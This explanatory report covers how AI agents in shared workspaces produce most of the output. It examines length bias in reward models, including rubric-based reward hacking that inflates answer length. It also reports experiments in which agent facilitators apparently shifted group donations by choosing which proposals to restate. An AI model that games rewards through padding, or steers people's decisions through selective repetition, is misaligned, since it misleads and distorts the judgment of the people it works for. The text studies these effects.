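# When AI agents produce most of the output in a shared workspace: effects on team discussion and evaluation, and the countermeasures

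## What unequal contribution is, and why agents contribute more

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks over many steps. They can post messages, edit documents and write code without a person typing each instruction. Companies increasingly put them in the same chat channels, documents and code repositories as their staff. An agent there can easily write more than any one person, and sometimes more than all the people together. This may affect whose ideas the group discusses and how it judges them.

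In a hypothetical channel, three people (Ruth, Omar and Lena) and one agent have an afternoon to decide when to release a new version of an app. By five o'clock, Ruth has posted five messages, Omar four, Lena three and the agent twelve.

### Measuring the imbalance

A member's turn share is that member's fraction of all the messages. The channel holds 24 messages, so the agent's turn share is 12/24, or 50%. How lopsided that is depends on the size of the group. The over-representation ratio allows for this by dividing a member's share by the share each member would have if all contributed equally. With *n* members the equal share is 1/*n*, so:

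ratio = share ÷ (1/*n*) = *n* × share

With four members, an equal share is 25%, so the agent's 50% share gives it a ratio of 2. An agent that posted half the messages in a ten-member channel would have a ratio of 5, because an equal share there is 10%.

Word share is calculated the same way, but from words instead of messages, and the two shares can differ a lot. For example, if the agent writes 80 words per message and people write about 20, the agent's word share will be higher than its message share.

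| Member | Messages | Turn share | Ratio (turns) | Words | Word share | Ratio (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 20.8% | 0.83 | 120 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Omar | 4 | 16.7% | 0.67 | 60 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Lena | 3 | 12.5% | 0.5 | 60 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Agent | 12 | 50% | 2 | 960 | 80% | 3.2 |

*How unequal is unequal?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures of inequality across a whole group, including the standard deviation of the members' shares and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes the same and rises towards 1 as one member takes over. The paper mentions a learning tool that prompts a group once its Gini reaches 0.50. The release channel's Gini for messages is about 0.29, too low to trigger that prompt. To reach 0.50 in this four-member channel, the agent would have to send three quarters of the messages, with the people splitting the rest evenly.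 The Gini coefficient also doesn't show which members contribute most, which matters a great deal when one of them is an agent.

### Output, attention, influence and credit

Turn share and word share measure output, which is different from power. In the release example, eight of the agent's twelve messages are progress notes on a test run, and nobody opens them. Lena's second message points out that the biggest customer has an audit on Friday. Everyone replies to it, and the group moves the release to Monday. The agent writes up the decision, and a manager who reads the write-up thanks Ruth, who set the agent up.

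The agent has the largest share of output. Lena has the largest share of attention (the time the others spend reading and answering a member) and of influence (how far the final decision moved towards what a member wanted or said). Ruth got the credit. Counting messages measures only output. Measuring attention requires data such as reading times or replies; Hu and colleagues count the turns that others address to a member. To measure influence, a researcher has to know what people wanted beforehand, and to measure credit, the researcher has to ask people who they think did the work.

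People who talk more tend to get more say, so the four are related, but agents' output can rise sharply while people still make the final decisions. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) reports an example from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's Jeff Wang said its count of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the main codebase) had risen tenfold in a few months, while headcount had grown by about 40%. That is roughly seven times as many per employee. A person still approved every merge, though Wang suspected that this step might disappear within a year.

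### Mixed channels in 2026

Channels like Ruth's are now a standard commercial product. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Tag, which puts its model Claude into the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude per channel that everyone there can see and give work to, and reports that an internal version creates 65% of its product team's code. That figure covers only code output and doesn't measure who decided what to build. Anthropic's Cat Wu told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier tools were "very single-player". In July the payments company Block launched a rival to Slack that gives agents their own identities and permissions, as Euronews' *Forget Slack and Teams* (2026) reported.

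Slack's own product, Slack Code, followed on 20 August. An agent opens a new channel from an existing conversation, carries over the context, posts updates as it works and closes the session when it finishes (Slack, 2026). It can publish code changes, web page previews and long documents there for people to review. According to Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, Slack Code is available on every Slack plan to customers with access to a partner agent, such as Claude, Devin or ChatGPT.

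In its case for separate channels, Salesforce admits that long agent work in ordinary threads "creates noise". TechRepublic's *Slack Code* (2026) observes that agents write software quickly and that keeping track of them is becoming the harder part. Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. It shows that any Slack customer can have a channel that mixes people and agents, but not how many teams work in one all day.

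### Why agents write more

The most obvious reason agents contribute more is that their messages take no human time to write. A person might spend ten minutes on a careful status update, while an agent's owner pays only a usage fee for the same update, though people still have to spend time reading it. Anthropic lets administrators cap spending by channel, but the fee is seldom a reason to withhold one more message. Agents also don't tire. Claude Tag can schedule tasks for itself and work on a project for hours or days.

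What people call "one agent" may be many copies running at once. Anthropic's staff delegate to many copies of Claude in parallel, and Wang told Nuñez about engineers who work with dozens of agents at a time. If five engineers each run twelve agents, and each agent posts one update an hour, the channel gets 480 agent messages in an eight-hour day.

How much an agent posts also depends on what triggers it. According to Anthropic's getting-started guide, mentioning Claude by name guarantees a response. Claude then follows the thread and may reply again without another mention. It may also answer messages that never mentioned it. With the "ambient" setting on, it volunteers information and follows up on threads where people have stopped talking.

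Vendors know that unprompted posts can become irritating. Claude Tag originally used a small classifier that judged each new message in isolation to decide whether to respond. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes its replacement, in which the model reads the wider channel and then replies, starts deeper work in a thread, passes the message to work already under way, or stays silent. Anthropic says it aims for the model to stay silent on most messages in most channels. Any member can also switch off the automatic responses. How much an agent posts unasked therefore depends heavily on the vendor's tuning and the team's settings.

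### Why the messages are long

The length of an agent's messages depends a good deal on how its language model was trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model learns to write longer answers.

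*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) compared the scores and lengths of 4,000 answers and found that longer ones tended to score higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how this affected the trained model. On a set of open-ended questions, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with about half on a set of technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the one trained with the reward model. The judges were AI models, which may favour longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

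The preference for longer answers probably comes from people. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators unconsciously mistake longer answers for more thorough ones. Public votes on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' choices between pairs of answers, fit this explanation. In August 2024, its operators began publishing rankings that control for length and formatting (LMSYS, 2024). In LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, answer length has a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers, the strongest formatting feature.

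Training no longer simply pushes models towards length. Model developers have tried to correct that bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct one and a padded correct one. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so strongly that they scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. OpenAI also gave developers who use GPT-5 a setting that makes its answers shorter or longer.

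Models' answers are still long. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short answer and counted the surplus characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the smallest surplus, at about 23 characters. Newer models tended to have a larger surplus, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21, under 5% of the variation), and models differed by a factor of ten or more. The surplus grows on harder questions. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the experts' answers averaged 536 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged about 2,320. Only one model wrote shorter answers than the experts. Much of the extra length was headings, uncontested points and background that the question did not call for. GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with about 990 words, so a model can be accurate without that much padding.

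Newer training methods can renew the pressure toward longer answers. Developers now often score answers against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy an item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in one such training run, although the link to the rubric is a correlation. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites broader data from the research group Epoch AI showing that output on benchmark questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and fivefold for reasoning models. The output of reasoning models includes intermediate steps that colleagues in a channel may never see.

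All of these measurements come from asking a model questions outside any team conversation. An agent in a channel works under different instructions, so its messages may not run four times too long.

### People talk unequally too

An agent's share of the output should be compared with shares in human groups, where people rarely contribute equally. *Assessing the quality of deliberative stakeholder consultations involving allied health professionals* gives turn and word counts for six meetings at two Canadian hospitals. In one four-person group, a single participant spoke more than 40% of the words, at least 1.6 times an equal share. That group spoke the most words of all six but took about half as many turns as its counterpart at the other hospital, so turn and word counts can give different pictures of human groups too.

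Hu and colleagues showed groups of three schoolchildren a windmill chart with one leaf per child, sized by the number of turns the child had taken. When asked whether they had taken part equally, the children consistently said no because the leaves were not the same size. Almost no conversation meets that standard, so Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between equally placed speakers to find out how uneven the shares still become. The unevenness depends on the number of turns, and a short conversation can be lopsided just by luck.

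On whether uneven talk harms groups, nearly everyone cites Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. The study gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, which the paper calls collective intelligence, accounted for over 40% of the variance. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation scored lower on this factor (r = –0.41 between the factor and the variance in speaking turns).

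The correlation between even turn-taking and good teamwork is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It comes only from the groups that wore badges to record their speech. When Woolley and colleagues put turn-taking, the share of women and social sensitivity (skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes) into one regression, only social sensitivity was statistically significant. Groups also weren't assigned to talk evenly, so good teamwork may just as easily cause even talk as result from it.

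Most of the later dispute is about the general factor. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) re-analysed data from six studies and found that the factor explained little of the groups' performance. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), Credé thinks that leadership, communication and decision-making skills each matter and that no single number captures them. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) defended the factor in reply. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) then pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups, found strong support for a general factor, and found that how a group collaborates best predicts it. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, which uses the same number of studies and groups, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now favour a hierarchy of three factors: collective memory,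 attention and reasoning.

The general factor could be real even if equal turn-taking had nothing to do with it, and the independent evidence for a link between them is poor. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, review two studies from outside Woolley's circle, by Bates and Gupta and by Rowe and colleagues. Neither found a relationship between equal turn-taking and collective intelligence. The pooled analysis is only indirect evidence, because "collaboration" covers far more than how much each person talks. *AI-Augmented Co-Design in Healthcare* reports a mild positive correlation between balanced turns and perceived performance, and almost none between the number of turns and the quality of the result as judged by experts. It had only six teams, too few to settle the question.

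Results for written channels are mixed. Barlow and Dennis, whose work Blanchard and colleagues also review, found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. By contrast, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that social perceptiveness predicted collective intelligence equally well online and face to face. The badge-wearing groups talked aloud, so one person's turn kept the others quiet. In a text channel, an agent can post twelve messages without stopping anyone from typing. Researchers have had to measure whether people type less anyway.

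## What happens to human talk when an agent joins

An agent displaces human talk when people write or say less because of it. Researchers measure this by comparing conversations with and without an agent, but the results depend heavily on whether the agent joins the group or replaces a member. If it replaces one of three people, only two are left to talk to each other, and human conversation shrinks even if the agent posts nothing. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, which are easy to mistake for each other.

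### An agent joins three people

Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) added an agent to groups of three strangers in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Each group decided how to split a donation among three charities. Each member chose a split in private, discussed it with the others in a five-minute text chat, and then chose a final split. Every group did this three times, with new charities and a different condition each time, in random order. The money was real ($7,200 in total), and groups that agreed more had more say over where it went. There were 846 different people in the sample of 879 participants, because some took part twice.

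In the model comparison, 204 people met three facilitators in turn (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), each with a minimal prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. In a separate strategy comparison, 675 people had one round with no facilitator and two rounds with Gemini 2.5 Flash under more careful instructions. One set of instructions was to summarise what people had said. The other, which Parisi and colleagues call "principles-based", was to step in only when it saw a problem from a list of common ones, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons. Every version was told to speak rarely.

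| Facilitator | Human turns | Human words | Agent words | Agent's turn share | Agent's word share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model comparison* | | | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.4 | 122.0 | 226.2 | 14% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3 | 116.2 | 538.5 | 37% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 99.5 | 578.9 | 32% | 85% |
| *Strategy comparison* | | | | | |
| None | 15.0 | 134.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Summarising | 14.0 | 128.4 | 186.1 | 23% | 59% |
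| Principles-based | 14.0 | 132.4 | 119.9 | 22% | 48% |

With the minimal prompt, Gemini wrote 82% of the words in an average chat (538.5 of 654.7) and took 37% of the turns. In a four-member chat, that is 3.3 times an equal share of the words and 1.5 times an equal share of the turns. Haiku posted only about twice per chat, well below an equal share of the turns, but still wrote about two thirds of the words because its messages averaged 113 words and people's about 10. Message counts alone would therefore understate how much of the chat Haiku wrote.

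How much the agent wrote depended on its instructions. The same Gemini model wrote 186 words per chat as a summariser and 120 as a principles-based facilitator. The prompts asked for one to three sentences at a time.

People wrote only slightly less with a facilitator in the chat, even though the agent wrote around half of all the words. In the strategy comparison, human turns fell from 15.0 to 14.0 with either version of the facilitator. Human words fell from 134.4 to 128.4 with the summariser and to 132.4 with the principles-based version. The standard errors are about 0.4 turns and 4 words, so the drop in turns is small and uncertain, and the drop in words could easily be noise.

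The model comparison suggests a much larger drop in human turns but can't establish it. People took 10.3 turns with Gemini, almost a third fewer than the 15.0 in the unfacilitated chats. However, the model comparison had no unfacilitated chats of its own, so the 15.0 comes from different people in different sessions. Both samples came from the same recruitment site in the same month, but people were not randomly assigned between them.

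Comparing the three models is safer, because every group worked with all three. People took 12.4 turns with Haiku, which wrote the least, and 10.3 and 10.9 with the two models that wrote more than twice as much. They also wrote fewer words with those two models. This is consistent with long agent messages leaving people less room to contribute, but the models also differ in many other ways.

### People preferred the wordier agents

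Participants in the model comparison preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku. They also rated Haiku much lower for making the discussion productive (3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1 and 4.2 for the other two). In the strategy comparison, participants preferred having a facilitator to having none.

The facilitators were meant to help groups agree, but neither had a significant effect on agreement compared with no facilitator. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement within groups rose by 28.9 points during the unfacilitated chats, by 31.8 with the summariser and by 26.4 with the principles-based version. There wasn't much room for improvement, because at least half of the unfacilitated chats ended with the maximum score. Facilitators might help more in harder disputes.

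Many of the people who preferred a facilitator said that it had included everyone, a point that came up 90 times in comments on the summariser and 106 times in comments on the principles-based version. The turn counts don't support this. Parisi and colleagues' measure of inequality, the variance in turns among the three people in a group, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the principles-based version. The principles-based facilitator flagged uneven participation 277 times and chose to invite quieter members in 251 of those cases, with no clear effect on how evenly people took turns.

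Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but their survey suggests that the illusion wasn't general. After each round, participants rated how heard and understood they felt, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The praise for inclusiveness came from people explaining why they had picked a facilitator, so it doesn't represent everyone. Some of them may have been right. A person whose point appears in the summary has been acknowledged to some degree, even with no extra turns, and the variance in turn counts doesn't measure that.

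The facilitators may also have changed which charities received the money. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less after chats with the principles-based facilitator than after unfacilitated chats, and 3.8 points less after chats with the summariser. Both differences had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after correcting for all eighteen comparisons (nine charities and two facilitators). But each charity came up in only about 75 groups per condition, and Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

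From the transcripts, they suggest that when facilitators restated a participant's proposed split, as they often did, an unusual proposal could look more official than it was. This would explain bigger swings in what groups decided, but it explains a consistent fall less well. Unusual proposals could be high or low, so they should partly cancel out over many groups unless most happened to be low. The summariser was instructed not to suggest allocations of its own, so if the effect is real, an agent can shift a decision just by choosing what to repeat.

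### An agent takes a teammate's place

Group Communication Analysis, a method that Nia Dowell, Tristan Nixon and Arthur Graesser published in 2019, is meant to measure whether people are answering each other, which turn and word counts don't show. Software estimates how close each message is in meaning to earlier ones and tracks this throughout the conversation. If Omar's messages tend to be close in meaning to what Lena has just written, he scores as responsive and she scores as having impact.

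Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, used the method on student teams at the University of California, Irvine. They randomly assigned 179 undergraduates to teams of three students or teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent, with 37 teams of each kind. The teams had 20 minutes in a text chat to rank 15 salvaged items by their value for survival, after a crash on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. Everyone had a random nickname, including the agent. These are the six measures and the average scores:

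| Measure | What it captures | Agent | Students with an agent | Students in all-human teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | How much a member contributes, whatever the content | 0.07 | –0.03 | 0.00 |
| Internal cohesion | How similar a member's messages are to that member's earlier ones | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Overall responsivity | How far a member's messages respond to the others' | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
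| Social impact | How far a member's messages draw responses from others | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Newness | How much new information a member adds, instead of echoing what anyone has said | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Communication density | How concisely a member conveys information | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each participation score matches the member's share of turns minus an equal share. In an average team, the agent sent 23 of roughly 57 messages, or 40%, which is 7 points above an equal share of one third.

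The message lengths for the agent and its student teammates appear to be swapped in the results table, which lists 7.96 words per message for the agent and 30.57 for the students. Choi and colleagues write that the agent's messages were nearly three times as long as the students', and their tests found no difference in length between students with an agent and students without one, who averaged 9.32 words. Both statements make sense only if the agent averaged about 31 words and its teammates about 8. On that reading, the agent wrote around 700 words per team, or roughly 72% of the total, and each student wrote about 140, even though the agent had been prompted to give short, natural replies.

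The agent's messages also resembled each other and added less new information than the students' did. Choi and colleagues conclude that the agent was repetitive and verbose. Its extremely low density is probably due in part to the length of its messages, because short messages score higher on that measure. Some of the repetition may have been useful. Students began treating the agent as a "secretary", asking it to go over the list again or say which items were left, and answering such requests lowers its score for newness. The agent could also misread what students meant. When a student closed one discussion with "fire", meaning that the team had done well, the agent took this literally and explained that matches don't burn on the moon.

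Students with an agent used more social words than students in all-human teams. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that people moved into social roles while the agent organised the task. They analysed 2,655 observations from 216 speakers as if the observations were independent, which probably overstates the statistical significance. Students' responsivity was slightly but not significantly higher with an agent, but the measure includes responses to the agent.

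Each student sent about 17 messages in a team with an agent and about 22 in an all-human team, a 20% drop that is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The number of messages each student received from other students fell much further, from about 43 to 17. About 22 of the missing messages would have come from the student the agent replaced, and only about 4 are missing because the remaining teammate wrote less. A company that puts an agent on a team instead of hiring a third person would see the whole drop. If it adds the agent to an existing team, only the drop from teammates writing less is relevant.

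*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a July 2026 study by Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and colleagues at Irvine, makes a stronger claim. Graffius (2026) describes the set-up in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. About 80 undergraduates discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text for 18 minutes. Sixteen teams had two students and an agent named "Clever Lamarr", and 17 teams had three students. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, and was limited to 50 tokens per message.

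The agent again talked the most, repeated itself the most and added the least new information. This time the students responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status in the team, and they felt less valued the more the agent dominated the chat. Fifty tokens is only about 40 words, so the agent can't have dominated by writing very long messages.

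The study compared only 16 teams with 17, so it has a good chance of detecting a difference in team averages only if that difference is large, about one standard deviation or more. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the differences they find. Only three of the students who worked with the agent were men, so Nixon and colleagues restricted some of their checks to women. Graffius, a consultant who promotes his own model of team development, also points out that the study did not vary how much the agent dominated. The link between dominance and feeling undervalued is therefore a correlation. Students who felt undervalued may have gone quiet and left the agent with a bigger share.

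Nixon and colleagues found the negative social effect almost from the beginning of the chat, which makes the agent's volume a less likely cause. If students withdrew because agent messages piled up, the difference should grow as the chat goes on. An immediate difference fits better with something present from the start, such as the team having one fewer student. Students may also have recognised the agent quickly by its style, as Graffius suggests. A third group, with three students and an agent, would help to separate these explanations.

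### People who wrote more

In some experiments people write more with an agent than without one. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports one such experiment, with 2,234 people on a platform first called MindMeld and later Pairit. Each person spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report, paired with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o. Partners shared a chat and an editing panel. The agent could write copy and choose or generate pictures, and the software prompted it every ten seconds to decide whether to act. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an agent, though 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

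People working with an agent sent 56% more messages than people working with a human partner, about 35 compared with 22. They made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves, because they told the agent what to write. If the dataset's total of 182,607 messages includes those sent by agents, as the description of the logging implies, each agent sent around 90 messages to its partner's 35.

People working with an agent also submitted 50% more ads each than people in human pairs, 5.8 against 3.9. But human pairs submitted more per team, 7.6 ads against 5.8 for a person with an agent. Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain per person came from the agent's help and how much from not having to agree with someone. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad, which must have taken some time.

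Raters scored the text in ads from human-agent teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the text in ads from human-only teams, and the images 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, both groups' ads performed about equally well.

The ads from human-agent teams were also more alike. Ju and Aral converted the text of each ad into a vector representing its meaning, then measured its distance from the average ad made under the same condition. The distance was 0.094 smaller with an agent (p < 0.001). It was smaller still for people who left more of the writing to the agent, but people chose how much to delegate, so delegation may not have caused the difference. Some similarity is unsurprising because more than a thousand people were in effect working with the same model. A channel with many agents could have the same problem.

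People also wrote more about the task when they worked with an agent. A classifier labelled each message, and the share about the task was 24% higher than in human pairs. Human pairs had a 23% higher share of social and emotional messages, such as apologising for a delay while getting coffee. In human pairs, a ten-point higher share of these messages was associated with about 0.4 more ads per person, but with an agent the association practically disappeared. This is a correlation, and pairs that were doing well may simply have been friendlier. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a team gains by cutting its small talk.

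The choice of what to count matters more when there are several agents. In *Towards AI as Colleagues*, Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built MultiColleagues, a brainstorming system in which one person talks with a panel of GPT-4o agents that play different professions. The 20 participants each chose three to seven agents, with an average of four. A typical session had 31.3 messages, of which the person wrote 8.3 and each agent about 5. Quan and colleagues describe this distribution as balanced. They explain that they averaged the agents' messages because adding them up would overweight the AI's presence.

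No single agent dominated the discussion. The person wrote 26.7% of the messages, an over-representation ratio of 1.3 in a group of five, and each agent's ratio was about 0.8. But the agents together wrote 73% of the messages, so the person read almost three AI messages for each one they wrote. In a workplace channel, where one engineer may run a dozen agents, the agents' combined share is a more useful measure than each agent's ratio, which could look modest while people's share keeps shrinking.

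Participants rated the panel higher than ordinary ChatGPT for engagement (5.7 against 4.5 out of 7) and for feeling like a teammate (5.8 against 5.1). One compared it to being a project manager chatting with a team in Slack. Agents in an open channel don't usually wait for permission to post, but this system paused after every agent message until the person replied, called in a facilitator or clicked to continue, so participants had chosen to receive most of what they read.

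### Turns, words and attention

The evidence that agents reduce the number of human turns is mixed. Three people working with a carefully instructed agent facilitator took about 7% fewer turns, and students who had an agent in place of a teammate may have taken 20% fewer. People paired with an agent wrote far more messages than people paired with each other, but all of those messages went to the agent because there was no other person in the team. An agent can therefore increase how much people write while reducing how much they write to each other, and a dashboard that counts human messages would show this as healthy participation.

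An agent's large share of the words doesn't by itself show that it displaced human talk. With the summarising facilitator, the human share fell from 100% to 41% without anyone writing much less, because the agent's words added to the total. But people need time to read those words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a participant would need 2 minutes and 15 seconds to read Gemini's messages under the minimal prompt, nearly half of the five-minute chat, and about 20 seconds to read everything the other two people wrote. The principles-based facilitator's messages take half a minute to read, and people lost only one turn with that version.

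This suggests that agents draw attention away from other people's messages before they reduce how much people write, and that the effect depends on how much time people have. The GPT-4 agent in the survival task wrote more words than Gemini did, but reading them all would have taken about 15% of the students' 20-minute session. In a channel that people check a few times a day, they can skip an agent's posts, but they may also miss a colleague's message among them. None of these experiments recorded what people read, so the reading times are estimates of how long the full text would take, and the people in the charity chats may have skimmed it.

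An agent can also affect what people talk about with each other, and the effect may continue after the agent has gone. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested this in two randomised experiments. In one, people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which was instructed to be either empathic or formal. Each then discussed the work face to face with another person, with no AI present. Everyone had the same task, so differences in how they spoke could be traced to the assistant's style. In the other, teams of three or four people solved a problem with a voice assistant that varied in how helpful it was and how human it sounded.

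Riedl and colleagues looked for people reusing a voice assistant's particular vocabulary more than the task alone would explain. They report that people used the assistant's language with each other, and that the assistant also affected which topics teams paid attention to, how similarly members understood the task and how cohesive they were. This happened even when people reported little trust in the assistant. The study measured cohesion partly through pronouns such as "we", which is indirect, but it also surveyed the teams.

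Riedl and colleagues think mere exposure is enough to cause these effects. If so, halving an agent's output might save people reading time without much reducing its influence on how they frame the task. Their two experiments varied the AI's style and quality, but not how much it said.

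## How a larger share of the talk becomes influence

In the release example, the agent wrote most of the words, but Lena's remark about the audit settled the date. Still, psychologists have found several ways that talking more can increase influence. Someone who talks a lot can crowd out facts that only one person knows, build support for one option, make an opinion seem common, or come to look like the leader. Almost all of this research is about people, mostly students, and much of it is decades old. A November 2026 study tested the link directly with AI agents.

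### Facts that only one person knows

Groups sometimes choose badly because a useful fact never comes up. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore sees three facts for A and four for B, and leans towards B, even though the group's combined facts favour A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

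Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to pick the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and his rivals had four each. In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, though the group still had all eight good points between them. Stasser and Titus warned everyone in the instructions that their information might be incomplete. Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose members each knew only some of his good points.

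Discussion didn't fix the problem. About 23% of the students with partial information preferred A before they talked, and about 19% did afterwards. Stasser and Titus argue that people mention only some of what they know and favour facts that support the option they already prefer. A fact that four people know is also more likely to come up than a fact that only one person knows, because any of the four might mention it.

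Stasser and Titus put this idea in words and counted members, but the same reasoning works for turns. Suppose Lena is the only one who knows about the audit, and there is a probability *p* that she mentions it in any one turn. The chance that she never mentions it in *n* turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1, the audit has a 41% chance of coming up in five turns and a 27% chance in three, a loss of about a third. A fact that all four members know would lose a smaller proportion. With five turns each, they have 20 chances to mention it, and it comes up 88% of the time. With three turns each, it comes up 72% of the time, a loss of less than a fifth. The two drops are similar in percentage points (14 for the audit and 16 for the shared fact), but the audit had a much lower chance to begin with.

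The real drop in human turns may be too small for this to matter much. In Parisi and colleagues' charity chats, three people took a total of 14 turns with a carefully instructed facilitator and 15 without one. That is about 4.7 turns each instead of 5, which lowers the chance that Lena mentions the audit from 41% to 39%. The formula also assumes that she is equally likely to mention it in every turn. If she knows it's important, she will probably mention it in her first message.

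An agent can also change which facts the group hears. If it works from documents everyone has read, it mostly repeats what the group already knows. But an agent that searches old files could bring up a fact nobody remembered, which would make a hidden profile easier to solve. It can't find something Lena has never written down, though it could ask her.

The experiment is a limited guide to workplaces. The candidates were fictional, the students had no stake in the result, and Stasser and Titus inferred what groups had discussed from what members remembered afterwards. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer facts when they believe their task has a provably correct answer. Finding the cause of a software bug is such a task, but choosing a release date usually isn't.

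### Support that builds up behind one option

Groups also tend to adopt the option that has attracted the most favourable comments. Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, describes how he and Hoffman measured this in leaderless groups of three or four people. They calculated each proposed solution's "valence" by subtracting the number of unfavourable comments about it from the number of favourable ones. Groups adopted the first solution to reach a valence of 15 about 85% of the time, regardless of its quality. Better solutions that came up later had little chance of serious consideration.

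Valence counts comments rather than supporters, and Maier warns that a vocal minority can raise it by pushing a solution hard. An agent could easily do this alone. If each of its messages contained two remarks in favour of a Friday release, eight messages would give that option a valence of 16 without support from anyone else.

However, the 85% figure may reflect what most of the group wanted from the start rather than an effect of the comments, because people praise options they already like. Stasser and Titus's results fit this explanation. In 52 of their 56 groups, no candidate had more supporters before the discussion than the eventual winner. In the 25 groups where three members favoured one candidate and the fourth favoured another, the fourth member's candidate never won. If initial support drives the decision, an agent that praises an option nobody wants may have very little influence.

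Later work gives some support to the idea that the group's running total has an effect of its own. *Individual and Group in Group Problem Solving the Valence Model Redressed* (Hoffman and Kleinman, 1994) compared the group model with several versions built around individual members, and the group model consistently explained more of what happened in 42 groups. *A valence-based account of group interaction and decision making* combines the two views. It predicts that discussion reflects people's individual opinions until a group solution emerges, and that group-level forces then influence it. If that's right, early comments could matter a lot, and an agent that answers within seconds will often be among the first to comment.

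These studies counted comments from people. Colleagues may discount praise from an agent, especially one that praises everything.

### One voice that sounds like several

Repeating an opinion can make it seem more popular than it is. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) showed this in six experiments. In one, 177 students read comments in favour of preserving open space from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. Some read one comment, some three comments from one man, and some the same three comments from three different people. The students then estimated how much support the idea had.

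| What students read | Estimated support in the focus group (1 to 7) | Estimated share of all homeowners in favour |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 5.43 | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 6.22 | 72% |

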